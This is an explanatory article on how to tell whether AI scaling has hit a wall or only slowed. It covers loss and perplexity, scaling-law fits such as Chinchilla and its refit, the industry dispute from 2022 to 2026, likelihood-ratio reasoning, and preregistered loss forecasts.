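# How to tell whether AI scaling has hit a wall or only slowed down

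## What scaling is and why people dispute whether it has stopped working

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving a model by making it larger and training it with more computation on more data. Large language models, which learn from text, power today's chatbots and coding agents, and their developers have for years treated scaling as the most dependable way to improve them. The practice is based on a pattern that TIME, in a November 2024 article, traced to researchers at the Chinese company Baidu. They found in 2017 that adding data and computing power improved machine-learning systems for images, speech and text by predictable amounts. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, noticed the same trend in 2020 and coined the term "scaling laws".

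Nobody has shown that the regularity must continue. Whenever a new model disappoints, people ask whether scaling has reached a limit, usually called a wall, or has only slowed for a while. The answer also matters for government policy. TIME pointed out that the United States assumed better models would keep needing more computation when it restricted exports of advanced chips and, in 2023, ordered developers to report their largest training runs.

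### Training and loss

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The parameters start out random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how the developer then runs text through the model, measures how well it predicted each next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual text more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens is called pretraining.

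Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, used to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers measure success in pretraining by the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.01 after "I really like" (these probabilities are invented). The negative natural logarithms of the three probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 4.61. Their average, 3.07, is the loss on this sentence, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, about 21.5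 here, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 21 or 22 equally likely words. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 would have a loss of 2.84 and a perplexity of 17.1. Because a model can memorise text it was trained on, developers compute the loss on text they kept out of training and call it the held-out loss.

The loss also measures compression, which explains why some researchers care about it so much. Greene notes that, with logarithms to base 2, a token's contribution to the loss is the minimum number of bits needed to store that token for a reader who has the same model. A model that predicts well is therefore a good compressor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards this as the core of modern AI. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes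 from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

Loss per token is hard to compare across models because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", with probabilities of 0.0125 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.01, so the second model predicts the sentence exactly as well as the first. But its loss is averaged over four tokens instead of three, so its perplexity is 10 rather than 21.5. Bits per byte removes this distortion by dividing the total number of bits by the length of the raw text in bytes. Both models need 13.3 bits for the 22 bytes that follow "I", or about 0.60 bits per byte. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists differences in tokenizers, the programs that split the text, among the reasons perplexity scores are hard to compare across model families.

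After pretraining, developers can spend more computation on post-training, particularly reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful outputs, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Developers can also spend more computation when the model answers, known as inference compute, by letting it produce a long chain of reasoning first. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, made this method prominent, although the idea was older. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* relays an example from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on poker programs, in which giving a program 20 seconds of computation on a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and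 training it 100,000 times longer.

Much of the confusion comes from not separating these three uses of computation. People who say scaling has stopped may mean only pretraining, while those who disagree may be thinking of all three.

### Why gains shrink even when scaling works

Scaling laws usually take the form of a power law. In a simple version,

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the held-out loss, C is training compute, and A and α are constants estimated from earlier training runs. E is the irreducible loss. Text is never fully predictable, since many words could reasonably follow "I really like", so even a perfect predictor would have some loss left. The part above E is the reducible loss, and under a power law each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of it.

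The table below uses made-up values: an irreducible loss of 1.50 and a reducible loss that starts at 1.00 and falls by 20% for every tenfold increase in compute (α is then about 0.097).

| Training compute (relative) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.500 | – |
| 10 | 0.800 | 2.300 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 2.140 | 0.160 |
| 1,000 | 0.512 | 2.012 | 0.128 |
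| 10,000 | 0.410 | 1.910 | 0.102 |
| 100,000 | 0.328 | 1.828 | 0.082 |

The law holds perfectly in every row, but the last tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than half as much as the first and takes 10,000 times as much added compute. The gain per unit of added compute has therefore fallen by a factor of about 24,000. Plotted against compute on a linear axis, these losses would drop steeply and then appear to level off.

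Scaling laws therefore predict diminishing returns, and finding them does not show that a law has broken. Showing that would require a gain smaller than the formula predicted in advance, and the prediction depends on good estimates of E, A and α. Shrinking gains can still be an economic problem. Obsolete raised this about o1, after OpenAI published a chart of its test scores rising with compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis and no absolute values. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so a developer may run out of money long before the line bends.

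### Measures of what models can do

Most people care less about a model's loss than about its downstream performance, meaning how well it does on tasks such as writing software or answering scientific questions. Individual tests quickly stop being useful for measuring progress, because models go from failing nearly every question to passing nearly every one, so researchers have looked for measures that stay useful for longer.

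The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one scale. Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate an ability for every AI model and a difficulty for every test, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. The ECI scores of two AI models can therefore be compared even if the models have no tests in common.

The time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, has a model attempt them, and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of two hours means the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

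Models can become more capable without a lower pretraining loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov and collaborators compared open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. They estimate that ECI scores at a given level of pretraining perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If that is roughly right, about half the progress of these models would have continued with no improvement in pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

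### The dispute from 2022 to 2024

The phrase "hitting a wall" entered the argument in March 2022, when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, published "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes its central passages. Marcus objected that scale reliably improved models' ability to predict words, which was not the comprehension that AI needed. He also called the scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever" and compared them to Moore's law, the long trend in chip production that had arguably begun to slow. The two objections are independent, because models could keep getting better at predicting words at the rate the scaling laws predict and still not gain comprehension. In that case, the first objection would be right even though the scaling laws still held.

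Prominent figures ridiculed Marcus's 2022 warning. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, wrote that AI was not hitting a wall, and neither were cars with AI-powered driving assistance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote: "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, a large advance on its predecessors. Marcus later conceded to TIME that there had been "some more progress" after his warning.

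In November 2024, people inside the industry raised doubts about scaling. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on Orion, a model OpenAI had not yet released. In May, Altman had told staff to expect a model significantly better than the last flagship. According to the employees whose accounts Obsolete quotes, Orion outperformed earlier models, but the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Orion might be no better than earlier models at coding. People who spoke to The Information blamed a shortage of high-quality text, and said training on text from older models made the new one resemble them. Reuters then reported delays and disappointing results at several laboratories, citing three sources, and Bloomberg published a similar report.

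Reuters also reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He described the 2010s as "the age of scaling" and said everyone was now looking for the next thing. His remark carried weight because he was one of the best-known believers in scaling, but it was about pretraining and did not rule out gains from other kinds of scaling. Both TIME and Obsolete added that Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, had much less money than its rivals and stood to gain if size mattered less.

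AI companies quickly denied that scaling had hit a wall. Altman posted that "there is no wall". A spokesperson for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told TIME that "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that critics had found reasons at every stage to expect scaling to end, and that it would probably continue. These companies had an interest in denying a wall, since they depended on investors who expected progress.

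Most of these people were quite possibly telling the truth. Anthropic's spokesperson was talking about scaling laws, which predict loss, while the employees disappointed by Orion were judging the quality of its work. A model can match its predicted loss exactly and still disappoint the people who use it. Expectations also mattered. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told TIME that people at the laboratories seemed to have expected a model that could write a doctoral thesis.

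Sevilla also questioned whether anyone had yet tried another increase in compute as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and came out 33 months later. Another hundredfold increase would have needed up to a million specialised chips (GPUs), and the largest known cluster in late 2024 had 100,000. The 20 months since GPT-4 without a comparable leap were therefore weak evidence that scaling had failed. Ege Erdil, then also at Epoch AI, took a middle position, arguing that each tenfold increase in scale had required innovations, so scaling alone might not be enough even if progress continued.

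OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That month Marcus declared that pure scaling had failed, citing xAI's Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still made basic errors in mathematics and spelling. But a list of remaining errors is weak evidence about a scaling law unless one also knows how many errors the smaller model made and how many the larger one was predicted to make. Marcus was judging scaling against the promise of artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people in all areas, which is a much more demanding standard than a predicted fall in loss.

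### The positions in late 2026

Two publications from November 2026 show where the disagreement now stands. One is the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reproduces the main conclusions of the report, which appeared on 10 November. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that it is "running into data and compute constraints", which shift the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports the panel's reasons, which are that new high-quality data is running short and compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel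 expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

The news site chose the phrase "running out of road" for that headline, and it is easy to read too much into it. The panel also called the pace of AI development since 2021 unprecedented. Its chair, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, planned to ask in a November talk why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go, according to the announcement in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026). The conclusion concerns supplies. A shortage of money or chips stops developers from moving further down the table above but doesn't change the numbers in it. A shortage of text is more serious for the scaling law itself, because using extra compute to train on the same text again may improve a model less than a formula fitted on fresh text predicts.

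Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and textbook author, argued the opposite on 22 November. OpenAI had that day published the held-out loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards, with the lowest values among its newest ones, and Raschka read the figures as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing. Raschka thought pretraining had merely become boring while attention went to reinforcement learning and to the software that lets models act as agents. Mowshowitz saw rapid recent improvement in the same chart, but also little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5, released between them, was an exception. Suspicions of a plateau in OpenAI's pretraining during 2025 therefore had a basis, even if the plateau later ended.

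OpenAI arranged its chart by date, so the chart cannot show how much of a fall in loss came from more compute and how much from better training methods or a better mix of text. Raschka, who is confident that pretraining still works, would "still love to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the x-axis".

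## What a wall and a temporary slowdown each predict

A plot of loss against calendar date can flatten because extra compute has stopped helping or because the developer has stopped adding compute. People call both a "wall", and use the word for several other disappointing results too. To test whether scaling has hit a wall, we first have to separate these meanings into claims that predict different observations.

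### Four hypotheses

- Steady scaling: the scaling law holds, and developers add compute and data as fast as before.
- Slower inputs: the law holds, but compute or data grows more slowly for a time.
- Task wall: loss keeps falling as the law predicts, but models stop getting better at the tasks people care about.
- Loss wall: loss itself stops following the law, so a run with more compute ends at a clearly higher loss than the law predicted.

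If the scaling law holds, the loss follows a power-law curve, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). The line is straight only after the irreducible loss is subtracted, leaving the reducible loss.

If a wall is a lasting failure of more compute to produce the improvement that the earlier relation predicted, then only the task wall and the loss wall qualify. Slower growth in inputs does not, however long it lasts. Cheaper chips could help a stalled developer resume progress, but they would not help against a loss wall.

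A shortage of training text is harder to classify. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast posted online, estimates that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP might need 240 tokens per parameter, or about 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including low-quality text. Developers can repeat text a few times with little harm to performance, but after that a larger run may do worse than predicted. A scaling law with a separate term for the amount of fresh text could predict this shortfall, and the run would then count as a case of slower inputs. Anyone testing for a loss wall therefore has to state how much fresh text the prediction assumes.

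### How slower inputs can look like a wall

Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Training time cannot keep growing like this for long. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that a run that starts later, with better hardware and algorithms, will outperform a very long one.

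A simple version of the argument gives a number. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and uses the hardware and methods available on the day training starts. A run of L years does an amount of computation proportional to L, but it starts L years before the deadline. If hardware and methods together improve by a factor g each year, the useful result is proportional to

L × g^(−L)

which is largest when L = 1/ln g. Epoch's estimates are a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold improvement in computing power per dollar. That makes g about 4.05 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues had put the limit at 14 to 15 months. Faster algorithmic progress shortens it: at sixfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the same formula gives 5.7 months. Epoch expected training times to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August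 2025 to September 2029.

Suppose the compute of the largest runs had been growing fivefold a year. Without the 1.4-fold contribution from longer training, growth would drop to about 3.6-fold, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 17. If each tenfold increase removes 20% of the reducible loss, as in the made-up example in the previous section, that loss would fall 12% a year instead of 14%. The trend would bend when plotted by date but stay on the same straight line when plotted by compute.

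The limit is uncertain. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* argues that two of the model's assumptions are false. Past runs were shorter than all but the tightest of the model's limits, but the data did not support its account of how researchers behave. Developers could make up for shorter runs by using more chips, but getting them takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five.

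OpenAI's published losses may show a temporary slowdown. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to them and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The pseudonymous writer gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and caught up using research and computing power it had accumulated. A lasting wall in loss would have prevented this acceleration. But without the compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the slowdown came from slower growth in inputs and how much from poor training methods.

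### Walls that belong to one method

Both kinds of wall can exist for one way of training and not for another. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Someone tracking only pretraining loss would have missed that progress. The similar losses would be evidence of a wall in pretraining only if o3's base model had used far more compute than GPT-4o's.

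Different ways of pretraining can also scale differently. A developer can save money by enlarging an existing model and training it further. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports that this works less well the more text the original model has already seen. Its fitted formula predicts that, with enough further training, a model that started with less training will overtake one that started with more. The paper tested this by doubling the size of a model with 15 million parameters and training it on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the results were too noisy to show whether the crossover happens. A company that only recycled old models could hit a loss wall that a rival training from scratch would not.

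An apparent task wall can also depend on which tasks are chosen. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that small models dominated more on hard mathematics problems than on knowledge-heavy tests. These comparisons are poor evidence about size alone because they mix models trained with different methods. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sorts 28 tasks into irregular patterns. Larger models did worse on some tasks, while other tasks showed no trend or a sudden jump in performance. A flat score on one test is therefore weak evidence of a general task wall.

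### What each hypothesis predicts

The table compares the four hypotheses for a single training method. Hypotheses marked (=) in the same row predict the same result, so that row's observation cannot tell them apart.

| Observation | Steady scaling | Slower inputs | Task wall | Loss wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss at the next compute jump | As predicted (=) | As predicted, but the jump comes later (=) | As predicted (=) | Worse than predicted |
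| Small and large models trained with the same recipe | Larger model gains on loss and tasks (=) | Larger model gains on loss and tasks (=) | Larger model gains on loss only | Larger model gains too little on loss |
| Task scores by release date | Rise at the old pace | Slow down (=) | Slow down or stop (=) | Slow down or stop (=) |
| Cost of each further gain | Rises (=) | Rises (=) | Rises (=) | Rises (=) |

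Most public argument is about the bottom two rows, which are the least useful for telling a wall from a slowdown. Rising costs would be evidence against a scaling law only if they rose faster than the law predicts. Slower growth in task scores rules out steady scaling but is consistent with the other three hypotheses. Progress in another method can also hide a wall. For example, if reinforcement learning is improving quickly, scores may keep rising after pretraining has stopped contributing.

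Steady scaling and slower inputs differ only in timing, so telling them apart requires records of compute and data. Concluding that there is a wall requires results that match one of the top two rows. Meta made a same-recipe comparison possible in 2024, when it released eight text-only Llama 3 models in eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, and then how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4 with ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or slightly above the trend. This is only moderate evidence against a task wall on those benchmarks at that scale, because GPT-4.5 appeared about two years after GPT-4, and better methods could have hidden a shortfall in the gains from compute.

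### How much one observation should count

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio near 1 should leave an opinion almost unchanged.

Suppose someone is sure that a lull in progress comes from either slower inputs or a loss wall, and gives the loss wall a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3). The probabilities below are illustrative guesses.

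| Observation | Probability under slower inputs | Probability under a loss wall | Likelihood ratio (wall to slower inputs) | New chance of a loss wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product release disappoints | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 28% |
| A tenfold run misses its predicted loss | 0.05 | 0.80 | 16 | 84% |
| A tenfold run meets its predicted loss | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 7% |

With these numbers, 18 disappointing releases would provide as much evidence as one large run that missed the loss its developer had extrapolated from smaller runs. It would take more than 18 if the releases weren't independent evidence, and successive products often share a base model.

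GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows why a disappointing product is weak evidence that scaling has hit a wall. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the last, and that continuing the pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. OpenAI instead used less than it had for GPT-4.5, and the result seemed to confirm the headlines about the death of scaling. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that new reasoning techniques had made post-training so productive that a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. It adds that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time to apply those techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. If Epoch is right, GPT-5 did not test what happens at higher compute.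 *Notes and updates on GPT-5* describes expecting a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but concludes that the lack of one did not mean that progress had stalled.

The figure most open to dispute is the 5% chance that a run misses its target even though the law holds. In a comment on *Leon Lang's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gwern argued that a bend often just comes from a badly set hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the model). Gwern added that scaling is much easier to break than to improve. If runs missed their targets 20% of the time even when the law holds, the likelihood ratio would drop from 16 to 4 and the chance of a loss wall to 57%. A developer could strengthen the evidence again by looking for mistakes and repeating the run.

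### A ranking from LessWrong

After the reports about Orion in November 2024, Lang complained on the same page that people who say "scaling breaks down" mean one of six very different things. The commenter Noosphere89 ranked these meanings by how strongly each would count against the "AI scaling thesis", roughly the idea that more compute and data reliably make AI better at economically important work.

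| Lang's scenario | Noosphere89's verdict | Nearest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss leaves its straight line | Weakest evidence against the thesis | Loss wall |
| The line stays straight but tasks do not improve | Stronger | Task wall |
| Tasks improve, but too slowly to justify the cost | Strongest short of refutation | Any of the four |
| One of the above, and better or synthetic data did not help | Refutes it | Usually a loss or task wall |
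| No pretrained, reasoning or agentic model benefits from scaling up | Refutes it | A wall in every method |
| Nothing that developers can scale up in two to three years justifies clusters costing about $100 billion | Refutes it | Slower inputs afterwards |

Part of this ranking looks wrong. The thesis as worded still holds if tasks improve at an unattractive price, because more compute is still making AI better. It fails for that method if tasks do not improve at all. The ranking makes sense only if "better" means "better by enough to pay for itself", which turns a thesis about ability into one about profit. The scenario in which better data fails to help has a similar flaw, since it includes cases where tasks improve too slowly to be profitable. If one batch of synthetic data failed, that would weaken the explanation that text had run short, but it would hardly refute scaling.

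Putting a bent loss curve last is easier to defend, because economically useful work can improve through reinforcement learning while pretraining loss stands still. But for someone asking whether a scaling law has broken, a bent curve should come first. Another commenter, p.b., thought the evidence pointed to poor economics despite better data, and added that the implications would be larger if a bend in the loss curve was the cause. So the scenarios overlap, and one may explain another. The commenter cubefox doubted that loss had bent, because the news reports blamed a shortage of good text. That inference is weak, since a shortage of text could itself bend the curve.

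Evidence has since counted against Lang's two broadest scenarios. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, apparently driven by reasoning models. That is hard to reconcile with a wall in every method, although better techniques could have contributed as much as scale. It doesn't settle the narrower dispute about pretraining, because the success of a new method doesn't show that the old one still works. The commenter johnswentworth had insisted in the thread that the question was whether doing the same things would keep producing gains, and that new approaches were only hypotheses at that point.

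Investment has continued too. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, and the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A halt in spending would have slowed the growth in inputs without showing that adding compute no longer improved models. The growth in spending is equally poor evidence that the scaling law holds, because companies would also buy chips for reinforcement learning or to serve more customers with existing models.

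## Predicting the loss of the next larger training run

A large run that misses its predicted loss is strong evidence of a wall only if the prediction was sound. Developers make such predictions by training a "ladder" of small models and extending the trend:

1. Choose a recipe, meaning an architecture, a mix of text and rules for setting the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and other hyperparameters.
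2. Train models of many sizes on different amounts of text and record the final loss of each.
3. Fit a formula to those losses.
4. Put the planned model's size and amount of text into the formula, and write down the result before training starts.
5. Train the large model with the same recipe and compare its loss with the prediction.

According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, the models should typically share an architecture and a training distribution, and differ only in parameter count and amount of training. If the largest model also uses a different recipe, its loss reflects that change as well as the change in scale.

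The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They proposed

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training on limited text. A and B set how large these two penalties are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. If α is 0.34, for example, a model with ten times the parameters has a size penalty 54% smaller.

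Training compute, C, is about 6ND. If a developer always splits compute optimally between model size and training text, the sum of the two penalties shrinks as a single power of compute. This gives the simpler formula from the first section, L = E + A × C^(−α), with different values for A and α.

Hoffmann and colleagues searched for the five constants that best fit the observed losses. They gave large errors less weight than squaring would, so that a few odd runs could not dominate the fit. They ran the search from each point in a grid of starting guesses and kept the best result, because a single search can stop at a poor answer.

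### Two fits to the same experiments

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The team used its results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For a model of that size the formula gives

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

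Suppose a developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between N and D. Each grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.16, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss is 1.86. A run that is on track should lower the loss by about 0.07.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart in the original paper. The table compares their constants with the published ones, and with more precise values they found in comments in the original paper's source file.

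| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty at 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Predicted loss with ten times the compute | 1.865 | 1.854 | 1.921 |
| Expected fall | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.053 |

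The refit predicts a fall in loss 27% smaller than the rounded constants do, and 22% smaller than the unrounded ones do. If the larger model finished with a loss of 1.90, someone using the published constants would report a shortfall of 0.035, half of the expected gain, and might suspect a wall. With the refit, they would instead report that the loss was 0.02 lower than forecast.

There is good reason to prefer the refit, because it matches the recovered losses better and implies an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio agrees with the other two methods in the original paper and with Chinchilla itself, whereas the published constants imply about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to rounding and to a search that stopped too early, and one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained an impossibly narrow confidence interval,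 which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

The practical advice from the Chinchilla work has held up better than its constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this is because the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with compute when the exponents α and β are nearly equal. A developer can therefore use the formula to divide a compute budget sensibly between parameters and tokens, even if its loss predictions are too inaccurate to reveal a wall.

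### Why the irreducible loss is so uncertain

Every model in a ladder has a loss well above the irreducible loss, E, so researchers have to infer E from how the curve bends. A higher E with steeper exponents can produce almost the same curve as a lower E with shallower ones. The Chinchilla fits show this. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the unrounded constants and the refit both give a loss of 2.53. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, they give 2.11 and 2.13. At 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, far outside the range of the experiments, they give 1.81 and 1.89, and at larger scales the gap widens towards 0.12, the full difference in E.

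E, the irreducible loss, limits how much further the loss can fall. In the refit, a model of Chinchilla's size has a loss 0.157 above E, and the standard error of E is 0.03. Two standard errors either way give a remaining improvement of about 0.10 to 0.22, and even that range assumes that the formula has the right shape.

Some researchers leave out E. A survey of the literature in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that in nearly all such fits, loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, while with E included, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.154. Starting from a loss of 1.94, the version without E predicts 1.73 after a tenfold increase in compute. Against that prediction, a run that matched the Chinchilla forecast of 1.86 would look like a serious failure of scaling.

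A more careful search for the constants does not remove the ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) made a standard fit to each of four published ladders, including the recovered Chinchilla runs and one from Meta's Llama 3. They then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the ladder. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of that spread arose because the standard search had not found the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

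These large factors correspond to small differences in loss. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, starting from Chinchilla, 14 times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.06 and 146 times by about 0.09. A small error in a loss forecast can therefore mean a large error in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

E also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on C4, a different collection of web text, and estimated E at about 1.87. A developer who changes the text or the tokenizer needs a new estimate of E.

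### Forecasts compared with real runs

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful prediction. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to the results of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, it used this curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. The actual loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI published the result only as a chart, which showed compute relative to GPT-4, and did not state the size of the error. Outsiders also do not know whether OpenAI had made other forecasts that failed. Still, the prediction extrapolated across a factor of 10,000 in compute, much further than any of the recent public tests.

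The strongest of those tests is Delphi, a set of models from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. Marin preregistered (published in advance) its forecast for a run with 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10²³ FLOP. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss. At a loss of about 2, that is an error of roughly 0.004.

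*Meta Models* (2026) reanalysed the same ladder, using 81 runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the loss of seven larger ones. Marin's own forecasts missed by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149. The gap between the two methods is larger than the entire gain expected from a tenfold increase in compute. The seven runs landed close to Marin's forecasts, so the plain fit's larger error was not caused by a wall. The previous section's illustration assumed a 5% chance that a run misses its target even though the law holds, which would be much too low for a plain fit to this ladder.

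The reanalysis also tested a machine-learning model that corrects the Chinchilla formula's errors. The model halved the average error, to 0.009, but was off by 0.032 at 10²³ FLOP, compared with 0.005 and 0.006 at the two smaller budgets. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that errors tend to grow this way because a small mistake in the exponent has a larger effect the further the line is extended. The researchers already had the final losses when they tested the machine-learning model, so its success is weaker evidence than a correct forecast published beforehand would be.

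Marin made another advance forecast in spring 2026, for a model with 129 billion parameters that uses 16 billion of them on each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gave the predicted loss as 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower. That is evidence against a wall at this scale, but the forecast was still inaccurate. If forecasts are routinely too pessimistic, a model could fall slightly short of the trend and still have a lower loss than forecast.

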